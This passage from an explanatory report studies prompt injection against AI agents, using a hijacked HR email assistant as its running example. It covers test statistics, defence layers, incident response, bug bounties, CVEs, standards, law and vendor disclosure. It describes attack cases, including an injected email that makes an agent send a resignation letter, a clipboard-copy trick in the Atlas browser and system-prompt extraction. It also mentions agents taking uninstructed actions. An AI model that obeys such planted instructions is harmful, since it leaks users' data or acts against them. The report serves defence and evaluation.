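Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what users do, zero successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about one scenario in 43 being vulnerable. Each scenario also allowed only ten attempts. In the coding test with probes on, which allowed 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker succeeded against Opus 5 about 14 times in 8,000 attempts. With ten attempts per scenario, the chance of seeing no successes would have been about half.

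*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* warns that tests of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds can make a defence look much better than it is. In its tests, a "sandwich" defence leaked secrets 0.4% of the time over 25 rounds of attack, and the worst leak scored 0.05 on a severity scale. Over 277 rounds, the leak rate reached 3.8% and the worst leak scored 0.95.

Anthropic also tested its own product before the live competition for Opus 5 began. The coding attacker had practised on older models, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the people who wrote the browser attacks could practise against auto mode. In September, Anthropic reported that its next model, Opus 5.5, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in its system card. The card also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

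Schneier on Security calls prevention impossible in the general case. A product can stop every attack in a finite test and still be vulnerable to others, so this is consistent with the browser result.

Schneier's claim can also be disputed. A reader replied on the blog that the paper Schneier relies on concerns jailbreaks, and that a different kind of model might separate trusted from untrusted text. The objection is reasonable, but it concerns models that might exist one day. For a department choosing a browser agent now, the test is good evidence that auto mode stops most attacks of the kind Anthropic tried. Calling prompt injection solved would require far more attempts by outsiders who could adapt their attacks to auto mode.

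### Removing one layer at a time

Researchers can find out which layers matter by switching them off one at a time, a method called ablation. No outside group appears to have published such a test of a commercial agent's complete set of defences. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) reviewed 19 layered defences in *Deletion Is Not Substitution* and found that 16 had been evaluated by removing or isolating parts. They then used a gateway from their own group to show how misleading the results of such tests can be.

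The gateway screens tool calls and sends borderline inputs to a classifier. In a test with 25,000 prompts, 7,453 reached the classifier. It judged 1,342 of them harmless, but the gateway released only 12 of these because the rest didn't meet the conditions in its other rules.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that switching the classifier off changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on how the gateway then handled the inputs the classifier would have judged. They also kept the classifier in place but replaced its answers with a constant, which showed that its answers could change at most 152 decisions, all about attacks. Even a much stronger classifier made little difference to the whole system.

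The HR department could make the same mistake. Suppose its software blocks every doubtful email unless a classifier clears it. If the department tested the classifier by removing it and letting all doubtful emails through, it would credit the classifier with stopping attacks that the blocking rule had stopped.

Overlap can also make useful layers look useless. If a probe and an action classifier catch exactly the same attacks, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both would let all of those attacks through. A fuller test would therefore try each layer alone and in combination.

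In Meta's LlamaFirewall tests, adding AlignmentCheck to PromptGuard 2 reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 7.5% to 1.75%, according to VentureBeat. The second detector stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that succeeded against the first alone, though Meta ran the test itself and used standard attacks.

*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tests three layers. A content filter stopped 78% of simple attacks but only 42% of sophisticated ones. Guardrails stopped 62% to 67% of attacks at every level of sophistication, and a check on the model's response caught about 60% of the attacks that got past both. If the filter and the guardrails failed independently, about 8% of sophisticated attacks would get past all three layers. If their failures overlapped as much as possible, about 15% would.

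Layers that all depend on a model can still limit damage when combined. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the worst leak through each such defence on its own had a severity of 0.9 or more. Together, the defences kept the worst leak in 5,000 attacks to 0.10. They still allowed some leaks, whereas the output filter alone prevented them all.

### The cost in time and refused work

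Some layers add very little delay. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, the content filter added 23 milliseconds to each retrieval and the response check 45 milliseconds to each answer. Together they made up about 2% of the total time with GPT-4, which took an average of 3.2 seconds to generate an answer. Layers that call another large model add more overhead. ARGUS, for example, increased token use by 24%.

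False alarms become a bigger problem with several layers, because any one of them can block legitimate work. Five layers that each block 1% of harmless actions would together block about 4.9% if their mistakes were independent, but only 1% if they all blocked the same actions. Layers that tend to block the same actions therefore raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks, and the varied layers that catch the most attacks may also block the most legitimate work.

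In Yang's test, one Claude judge wrongly flagged 18 of 379 harmless actions and another wrongly flagged 16. A system that stopped an action if either judge flagged it would have stopped between 18 and 34 of these harmless actions, or 4.7% to 9.0%. Anthropic doesn't report how many legitimate tasks its safeguards interrupted in the coding, computer-use and browser tests.

How many user tasks an agent can still complete also depends on what happens after an alarm. *AgentVisor* (2026) describes a system with several checks on an agent's actions. During indirect attacks, the agent completed 13.33% of user tasks when the system only blocked suspicious requests, and 66.67% when it removed the injected task and let the agent continue. With the second approach, the HR officer's assistant would refuse to send the staff record but still summarise the rest of her mail.

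## Testing, monitoring and incident response in operation

Published error rates describe defences as they were when tested. A month later, the vendor may have replaced the model, and staff may have connected an HR assistant to the payroll system. An organisation that runs agents therefore has to keep track of them, retest them after changes, monitor what they do and prepare for a successful attack.

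### Agents and their owners

Nobody can revoke the permissions of an agent they don't know about. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is an industry group. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) begins its preparations with an inventory of every model in production, including its owner, data, risks and importance to the business. For an agent, the inventory also needs to cover permissions. The HR assistant's entry could look like this:

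| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of HR systems, with a named deputy |
| Account | Its own service account, separate from any officer's |
| Can read | The HR mailbox and staff records |
| Can do | Send mail inside the company and to the payroll firm |
| Can remember | Notes from earlier sessions |
| Versions in use | Model, system prompt and each tool |
| Who may switch it off | The owner, the deputy and the security team |

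Without the last line, an engineer who discovers a leak on a Friday evening may wait until Monday for permission to stop a tool the whole department uses. In CoSAI's sample division of duties, an incident commander is accountable for that decision, an engineer carries it out and the lawyers advise. CoSAI also recommends rehearsing an attack every quarter.

An inventory compiled by asking each department will miss tools that employees installed themselves. The incident scenario in a Microsoft playbook (2026) involves an injection through such an unapproved tool. A list of all applications with access to company mailboxes would reveal some of these tools.

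### Tests before release and after changes

Before release, the team can turn each path in its threat model into a test. To test the path from an incoming email to the mail tool, the team plants a hostile email in a test mailbox, fills the database with invented staff records and checks whether the assistant emails any of them out. It also measures how many ordinary tasks the assistant completes.

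The team then repeats the tests after every change. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to log changes to connectors, permissions, model versions and guardrails, and the team can use the same list to decide when to retest. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording agent runs, points out that model providers also alter weights and routing without notice. The list won't cover those changes, so some tests have to run on a schedule.

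A single run of each attack is not enough. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ in each independent run, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing an attack succeed at least once, testers need 59 independent runs if it works 5% of the time and 299 if it works 1% of the time. A team that tries each attack once after an update will usually conclude that nothing has changed, even if the assistant has become noticeably easier to hijack.

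If the new version does worse, the team can restore the old prompt and settings if it kept them. It may not be able to restore the old model if the vendor has withdrawn it. Saved attacks are only a static test, so a vendor or a large company needs a way to keep finding new ones.

### OpenAI's loop for the Atlas browser

ChatGPT Atlas is a browser with an agent that can click and type on websites where the user is logged in. When OpenAI launched it in October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had built rapid response systems to block attack campaigns, and that users were already posting injections that worked. One hid a command behind a button that copied the attacker's text to the clipboard when clicked.

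OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explained in December how the company looks for such attacks itself:

1. A language model trained as an attacker proposes an injection, such as the text of an email.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on this text and returns the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker revises the text and tries again several times before it submits a final version.
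4. Reinforcement learning uses the outcome to make the attacker better at the next attempt.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the browser agent against the attacker, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed.
6. Staff use the recorded runs to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's context and other safeguards.

OpenAI then runs the attacker against the improved system. It can also feed in methods it sees real attackers use. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over them because it can see the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't. Reinforcement learning suits the task because a long attack may give no sign of success until its last step.

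In one attack the loop found, an email in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter instead. OpenAI says its agents are designed to ask before sending an email, but it doesn't say in its account of the demonstration whether this one asked.

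OpenAI had given all Atlas users a newly trained agent by the time it published this. It reports that the attacker could steer agents through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports. OpenAI doesn't report the attack success rate before or after the update, the number of attacks, the effect on ordinary tasks, or the time from discovery to repair. It also doesn't say whether repaired weaknesses came back or whether anyone outside the company checked the result.

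The examples show that the attacker finds real weaknesses, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell from them how much safer the update made Atlas. The rates OpenAI later published for GPT-Red don't show this either, because they are for other models. OpenAI claims only "early promise" and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. Outside experts called the risks "a feature not a bug", according to Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*.

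Although the HR department can't retrain a vendor's model, it can do its own version of the sixth step by saving every successful attack as a test and tightening the rules or permissions that let the attack through.

### The records an investigator needs

If the assistant sends a staff record to the wrong person, it may have followed an injection or confused two similar names. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) warns that the two are hard to tell apart afterwards without a record of how the agent reached its decision. The department needs to know which happened. A recipient rule might fix both problems, but only an injection means that the same text could put other agents at risk.

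Two lead authors collected input from 23 experts on what such a record should contain. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, published the resulting list. Together with the log fields that CoSAI recommends, it gives the HR department these main records:

| Record | What it tells the investigator |
|---|---|
| Everything the model read | Whether the stranger's paragraph reached it |
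| The origin of each text | Whether it came by email, in a forwarded message or from a saved note |
| Tool calls, with arguments and responses | Which staff record went to which address |
| Versions of the model and system prompt | Which system to reproduce |
| Reads from and changes to memory | Whether the injection could affect later sessions |
| The account used and who started the task | Whose permissions the assistant had |
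| Freedom to act, as designed and as used | Whether the officer approved the email |
| Times and a session identifier | Which events belong together |

The log must include the model's original output, since the same input may produce a different answer if run again. Software outside the agent should assign the origin labels, because a hijacked agent might label the stranger's text as the officer's. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating groups of agents, makes the same proposal. A hijacked agent might also edit the log, so the agent should not have permission to change past entries.

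When several companies' agents work on one task, each company may have a record of only part of what happened. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to build the logging and for the companies that deploy agents to configure and protect it. Whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents should keep the separate logs consistent.

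This logging creates a second copy of the mailbox and the staff records, which also needs protection. It is best to leave passwords and working tokens out of the logs and record only an identifier for each. Deleting logs early protects privacy but can erase evidence of an attack. Pustozerova and colleagues note that even the EU's six-month minimum for keeping certain logs may run out before anyone recognises an attack that builds up slowly.

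### Working through the stranger's email

On 5 March, the HR officer asks for a summary of her mail, and the assistant sends a staff record to the stranger. On 26 March, the employee reports that a man has phoned her and quoted her salary. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a similar case, in which an injection has worked against a company's assistant for three weeks. It says very few organisations have a documented plan for this.

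The security team copies the logs, the assistant's memory and the email before changing anything. CoSAI recommends this order because containment can destroy evidence, but if the assistant were still sending records, the team would need to stop it first. The team then revokes the assistant's credentials for the mailbox, the records service and the mail tool. Microsoft's training material for security teams lists revoking credentials among the steps that ordinary procedures leave out. The officer can keep working because the assistant has its own account.

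The team then moves the email to a store that no agent can open, because investigators need it as evidence but no other agent should read it. To find other agents that have already read it, the team searches the logs for the message's identifier, then for distinctive phrases, since a forwarded copy has a new identifier. The team finds that a recruitment assistant read a forwarded copy and saved a summary in its notes. It revokes that assistant's credentials as well and checks who or what has read the notes since.

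Both assistants' memories may now contain a reworded version of the stranger's instruction. The safest remedy is to restore each memory to a version saved before the assistant read the email, although this also discards every legitimate note added since then. If no such version exists, the team has to clear the memory or trace each note to its source.

The team tests whether the stranger's paragraph caused the leak by replaying the officer's request in a closed copy of the system, with invented staff records and a mail tool that sends nothing. It runs the request 100 times with the paragraph and 100 times without it. If the assistant tries to send a record in eight of the runs with the paragraph and in none of the others, the paragraph very probably caused the leak.

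A replay that never reproduces the leak doesn't rule out the email as the cause, because an attack that rarely works can fail in all 100 runs, and the vendor may have changed the model since 5 March. Attackers can also make replay harder. *HANSARD* describes how they could spread the steps of an attack over several interchangeable agents, so that removing any one of them from the replay doesn't change the outcome. Investigators then have to remove agents in groups.

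If the team uses a language model to search the logs, that model will also read the stranger's email. CoSAI warns that attackers can target such tools and suggests running them in isolation.

For the repair, the team adds a rule that blocks staff records from going to unknown outside addresses, then reruns the replay and the usual tests. It restores the assistant in stages, starting with summaries and returning the mail tool only after a period of closer monitoring.

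The employee shouldn't have to wait for all of this. As soon as the company has confirmed from the log what the assistant sent, it can tell her exactly which details the stranger has, so she can protect herself. It can also check the log for other employees who need the same message. The lawyers have to check which authorities to inform and by when. CoSAI advises that everyone involved review what happened within two weeks of resolving the incident, without looking for someone to blame.

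### Reporting the flaw to the vendor

If the replay points to a weakness in a vendor's product, the department can report it. Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors. Of these vendors, 40% ran a bug bounty, but 36% had no public channel for reports, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Ten policies accepted prompt injection and four excluded it, while three accepted jailbreaks and eight excluded them.

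Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems rates an injection by its effect. An attack that steals another user's data or takes privileged actions is Critical if it needs no user interaction, and Important if the user has to click something. Microsoft gives no such rating to an injection that only changes the text of an answer, and it does not count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability. The theft of the staff record would probably be Critical, while a false summary that led the officer to pay a fraudster might get no rating. To earn a reward under the Microsoft Copilot programme, a flaw also had to be reproducible on the latest version.

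Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* confirms that the company opened a separate reward programme for AI flaws in 2025. The programme's examples include an injection that summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that an earlier programme excluded jailbreaks partly because they usually affect only the user's own session.

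Vendors that exclude AI flaws most often say that the reporter hasn't shown a security impact (eight vendors) or that the model is behaving as expected (seven). Five say the results can't be reproduced consistently, and two say they can't patch the flaw. Piao and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model.

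Both positions have some merit. A vendor can repair little if all it learns is that the model obeyed the reporter's text, but it can close the route by which data left. The HR department's report should show that an outsider's email led to the loss of another person's data, which tool call sent the data out, and how many of the 100 runs succeeded.

### When a flaw gets a CVE number

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue that gives each known flaw a number, so that everyone can refer to it in the same way. Authorised organisations, including many vendors, assign the numbers. The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* separate the decision about whether something is a vulnerability from the decision about whether to assign it a number.

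Prompt injection does not fit neatly into this catalogue. NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers should generally go to applications and software frameworks, because a model's susceptibility to hostile input is a statistical property that developers must manage in the application. A working group that reported to the CVE Board also found that most problems arise in applications, and it drafted guidance on when to assign numbers to injections.

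On this view, a flaw that lets an email make a commercial assistant send out staff records could receive a CVE number, as EchoLeak did, but the discovery that a model follows a particular sentence would not. A flaw in an assistant that the HR department built for itself would hardly need one, since no other customer has to install the fix.

In practice the boundary is less clear. In November 2026, CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident centre, listed 29 vulnerabilities under the catalogue's category for prompt injection. The newest lets logged-in users of OpsTree REMS extract the product's hidden system prompt, which Microsoft would not count as a vulnerability. The total does not indicate how common injections are, because vendors can file them under other categories and many never receive a number.

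### Detection, repair and recurrence

For ordinary software, researchers can measure how long repairs take. *SoK* (2026), a study of AI in vulnerability research, measures the time from report to repair using Chrome's public bug tracker and ten years of advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys reports of flaws.

No comparable figures for prompt injection appear to be public for detection times, repair times or how often a repaired weakness returns. Some vendors promise to respond to AI reports within a set period, but that doesn't show how long the work takes. Microsoft says in its training material that improvised responses give attackers more time, but doesn't say how much. Individual cases such as Cline's aren't enough to establish an average. Repair times may also be changing. Participants at a July forum of the CVE Program (2026) reported that AI tools were producing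 more vulnerability reports and adding to the work of checking them and repairing the flaws.

These times are also harder to define than for ordinary software. In the HR case, detection took 21 days and happened only because the stranger phoned the employee. Average detection times cover only the attacks that someone noticed.

"Repaired" can also mean either that the vendor closed one route for stolen data or that it retrained the model. If the stranger later gets a record out through an image URL, the model has failed again, but the HR department's rule on recipients still works. A company that tracks recurrence should therefore count repeated model failures separately from repeated failures of the repaired route.

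## Standards, law and public disclosure

The employee whose salary was revealed to a stranger may ask whether her employer or its software vendor broke a rule. Most official documents on prompt injection are voluntary, and the binding laws that could apply were written for broader problems.

### NIST's taxonomy and its work on agents

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning published by NIST, the US standards institute. According to an OECD summary, it covers direct and indirect prompt injection and pairs each kind of attack with defences and their limitations. It also classifies attacks by whether they violate a system's privacy, integrity or availability. In the HR example, stealing a staff record violates privacy, a false summary violates integrity, and an email that makes the assistant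 stop with an error violates availability.

The taxonomy is meant to give vendors, customers and the writers of other standards a shared vocabulary. It is not binding and sets no test. NIST (2026) published a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026, which focuses on attacks on agents and indexes them separately.

NIST has also started to work on agents directly. In January, CAISI (2026) asked the public how to measure and improve agents' security. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it says supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. The proof is a reason to retest an assistant regularly, but it doesn't establish what test result is acceptable.

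Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the principles for managing agents' identities that NIST published in October. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, which is also the idea behind a reference monitor. NIST lists prompt injection among the threats and says that "guardrails alone are insufficient". It concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

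A second October document, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), is voluntary and mainly meant for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. ("Super intelligence" is the term that US federal agencies now have to use for AI.) The document's central concept is the control incident, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits. An action doesn't count as uninstructed if an adversary directed the agent to take it, so if the stranger's email made the HR assistant send the record, that was not a control incident.

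Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of a security company, objects to the document in an opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026). Its summary describes victims as "dangerously exposed", but the gap in guidance for them is smaller than that suggests. A hijacked assistant is still an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the new term was defined in contrast to that older definition. Many of the document's practices, such as revoking credentials and keeping tamper-resistant logs, are useful for both kinds of incident.

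The distinction causes a practical problem, because investigators may not know until after a replay whether an injection was involved. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is still considering a similar division of SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, with one part for cybersecurity incidents and another for misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. A company that assigns the two kinds of incident to separate teams would need a joint procedure for the first few days.

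### Joint guidance for organisations that use agents

In May 2026, six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), which advises governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. In its first example of an attack, which resembles the HR department's, an attacker puts malicious prompts in phishing emails to get an agent that monitors the mailbox to download malware.

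The agencies recommend filtering for injected instructions, keeping permissions narrow, considering how far each data source can be trusted, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent should also have no write access to its own logs.

The strictest advice is in the introduction, where the agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out the HR assistant, because staff records are sensitive. The later advice on approving high-impact actions is mostly relevant to organisations that have already gone further than the introduction recommends.

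The agencies call for adversarial testing throughout an agent's life but set no maximum attack success rate. They admit that current evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in meaning and only partly reflect real use, which makes reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". Passing a mandatory threshold would therefore be weak evidence that an agent is secure.

### ETSI EN 304 223 and ISO/IEC 42001

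*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025), or EN 304 223, is a European standard. It builds on a UK government code of practice, which the government plans to align with the standard, according to Wired-Gov. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it, but their adoption doesn't oblige companies to follow it. Its entry in Estonia's catalogue of standards (EVS, 2025) lists no related EU directive or regulation. A company therefore has to comply only if it has promised to, for example in a contract, or if some other rule requires it.

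ETSI mentions indirect prompt injection only once, in the introduction. The attacks it lists for threat models are data poisoning, which corrupts training data, and two methods of extracting information about that data. Indirect prompt injection, such as instructions in a stranger's email, still falls under the general requirement to withstand adversarial attacks, because ETSI defines these as specially crafted inputs that make a model produce errors or unintended outcomes.

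The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. For the HR assistant, the difference matters in these provisions, where the vendor is the developer and the HR department's company is the system operator:

| Provision | Who must act | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Give the assistant only the permissions it needs on other systems | Both | Required |
| Test before release and before deployment | Vendor, then company | Required |
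| Use independent security testers | Both | Recommended |
| Share test findings with the company | Vendor | Recommended |
| Report threats that the vendor cannot resolve | Vendor to company, company to users | Required |
| Test a major update like a new version | Vendor | Recommended |
| Log the actions of the system and its users | Company | Required |

A vendor that follows only the requirements of ETSI EN 304 223 must tell the company that prompt injection remains unsolved, but it doesn't have to disclose its attack success rate. ETSI leaves assessment methods to a companion specification, TS 104 216. EN 304 223 doesn't state what kind of attacker a test must include, how many attempts the attacker gets or how many may succeed. Under EN 304 223 alone, a vendor could pass with a static test such as AgentDojo's standard attacks.

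ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a voluntary international standard for AI management systems. A company that adopts it has to assess the risks of its AI systems, assign responsibilities, monitor the systems and correct problems. It can pay an outside auditor to certify that it does so. The certificate shows that the company has a process for managing risks. The standard sets no limit on successful injections, so two certified companies could sell assistants that differ greatly in how easily a stranger can hijack them.

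### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, and Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. The article lists attacks that the provider must address where appropriate, including data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't name prompt injection, but an email containing injected instructions seems to fit the second description.

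Article 13 also requires the instructions for use to state the level of cybersecurity for which the provider has tested the system and which the customer can expect. Of the rules discussed here, this comes closest to requiring measured results. However, it prescribes no metric, so one provider could report success per attempt and another per scenario.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as certain uses in employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

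The high-risk employment category covers systems that help select applicants, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to personal traits, or monitor performance. The assistant summarises mail and sends documents, so it probably falls outside this category even though an HR department uses it. If the HR officer started using it to rank applicants, it would probably be high-risk, and hidden text in a CV would then become a compliance problem under Article 15.

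Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. Those whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must carry out and document adversarial testing. This testing concerns very large-scale harm, and the Act doesn't require developers to publish how often prompt injections sent by email succeed.

### Reports of exploited vulnerabilities

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. Most of its rules start on 11 December 2027, but the text sets an earlier date, 11 September 2026, for the duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities. Once a manufacturer learns of one, Article 14 gives it these deadlines:

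1. Within 24 hours, it sends an early warning to the responsible national incident team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.
2. Within 72 hours, it provides more detail about the product, the vulnerability and any countermeasures.
3. Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, it submits a final report.

The manufacturer also has to inform affected users. "Actively exploited" means there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw without the system owner's permission. A case like EchoLeak, with no known victims, wouldn't trigger the duty.

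It's less clear when a prompt injection reveals a vulnerability in the legal sense. The Act's definition includes any weakness or susceptibility that a cyber threat can exploit, which could cover a model's tendency to follow injected text. A vendor that considers this tendency expected behaviour might report only how the data left the system. The Act also covers products more clearly than standalone web services, so the same assistant might be covered inside a desktop mail program but not on a website.

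US state laws on the most capable models target much greater harm than the theft of a staff record. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The effect of an audit law such as Illinois's SB 315 depends on what the auditor has to examine. An audit that covered only a developer's plans for catastrophic risk wouldn't show how easily a stranger can hijack an email assistant.

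### Who answers for the stolen record

If the HR department's company is in the EU, the clearest rules come from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which applies whether or not AI was involved. The company decides why and how it uses staff data, so it is the controller and must protect the data with measures appropriate to the risk. It must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the employee without undue delay. The three weeks before anyone noticed the theft don't count towards the 72 hours, but the company can't delay notifying the authority until the replay establishes the cause.

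A vendor that handles the data on the company's behalf is usually a processor under the GDPR. It must tell the company about a breach without undue delay, and it is liable for damage if it broke its own GDPR duties or went against the company's lawful instructions.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-340/21 that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove its measures were appropriate. The HR department's test results, permission settings and logs are therefore valuable as evidence.

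Beyond this, responsibility is mostly open to argument. The employee's lawyer could argue that the company should have restricted outside recipients, because security agencies had recommended narrow permissions. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review predict something similar in the US, with the key practices from October becoming a benchmark for reasonable design and deployment, although the document itself says it isn't legal guidance.

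The company may in turn blame the application builder, which could have added a recipient rule or a clear approval window. The builder may reply that the customer chose to connect the assistant to staff records. New EU product liability rules, which cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. But they don't compensate for a breach of privacy alone, so the employee would probably have to rely on the GDPR.

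The model developer is further removed, and it can point out that it warned customers about prompt injection and that the builder decided which tools the model could use. The builder's best answer is that only the developer can train the model. The builder's position is weaker if it used the model through an interface that lacks the safeguards in the developer's own products. VentureBeat advises buyers to get written confirmation of which published attack rate applies to their version.

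Contracts can settle some of these disputes in advance. Participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop wanted stronger terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. For the HR department, useful terms would include how soon the vendor must report an injection, which logs it must hand over and who pays for the investigation.

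The HR officer is the least to blame. She asked for a summary and may never have known that the assistant could be hijacked. Willison, whom VentureBeat quotes on Anthropic's Cowork product, thinks it is unfair to tell ordinary users to watch for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection, and the studies of approval windows support him.

### What the developers disclose

Without a required format, buyers depend on what each developer chooses to publish. VentureBeat compared four developers in mid-2026:

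| | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google, Gemini 3 | Meta, LlamaFirewall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it measured injection | Tool use, coding, computer use, browser | Connectors | No published results | AgentDojo's simulated tasks |
| Results for repeated attempts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Live test with a reward for outsiders | One week | None for injection | None found | None found |

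For attacks through connectors, which link ChatGPT to other services, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, compared with 0.998 for the earlier GPT-5.4-thinking. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, the attack success rate rose from about 0.2% to 3.7%, which is 15 to 25 times higher, allowing for rounding. The change looks much smaller when reported as a robustness score. OpenAI didn't describe it as a regression, whereas Anthropic stated that Opus 4.8 was worse than Opus 4.7 at resisting attacks in coding.

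Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Opus 4.6, show why separate results for each surface matter. In one restricted coding environment, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Averaging the coding and interface results would have misled buyers of either product.

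OpenAI has since published more, and its September card for GPT-6 Astra gives a failure rate against its own automated attacker and a success rate within 15 attempts for attacks that Gray Swan collected. Anthropic's July card for Opus 5 still reports results separately for coding, computer use and browsing, with and without safeguards. Some of the most useful numbers for Meta and Google come from outsiders. Anthropic, a competitor, tested Meta's Muse Spark, and the public competition's analysts tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

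Even the most detailed reports are hard to compare over time. Anthropic dropped its measure of direct injection with Opus 4.6, arguing that indirect injection is the greater threat to companies. It later stopped reporting ART as well, so buyers can't follow either measure across all of its models.

### A common format and its risks

A common format would let the HR department put two vendors side by side. At a minimum it would need to state:

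- the exact product and which safeguards were on
- the number of scenarios and attempts, with success rates for both
- who wrote the attacks and whether they could practise on this model
- how many legitimate tasks the safeguards interrupted

It would also remove a penalty for openness. Anthropic's browser results for Opus 4.8 without safeguards look alarming when a competitor has published nothing, even though the competitor's product may be worse.

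The main objection is that developers will train their models to do well on the tests whose results they have to publish. MetaSecAlign did well on AgentDojo but failed against an adaptive search, which shows that a good score on a known test can be weak evidence of security. If regulators set a maximum attack success rate, developers would have even more reason to concentrate on the official test.

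This is a stronger argument against a fixed set of attacks than against a fixed format. Testers could require the same information every time but keep the attacks secret and replace them regularly. Other researchers couldn't check secret tests, so the testers would have to release the attacks after retiring them. They would also need to run older models on the new attacks to tell whether a lower attack success rate came from a better model or an easier test. The British and American government institutes helped develop the IPI benchmark and could run such tests with less of a conflict of interest than the developers.

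### Whether compliance reduces attacks

Neither ETSI's standard nor the joint guidance from May includes evidence that organisations that follow it suffer fewer successful injections. Counting real incidents would be a poor way to test this. If 2% of organisations suffered a successful attack in a year and compliance halved this to 1%, a study would need about 2,300 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers would also have to find attacks that victims miss, and account for the possibility that companies seeking certification were already more careful.

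The evidence for individual measures is better, but it varies. Both documents call for narrow permissions, which worked well in Hagverdiyev's experiment. The joint guidance also recommends injection filters and human approval, which missed many attacks in tests. A checklist that counts every measure equally would hide these differences.

Researchers could directly test whether complying with a standard protects staff records. They could build two copies of the HR assistant, apply the standard's requirements to one, and give the same adaptive attackers equal time on both. If the attackers extracted as many records from the compliant copy as from the other, the company would know that its certificate had not made the employee's data safer.
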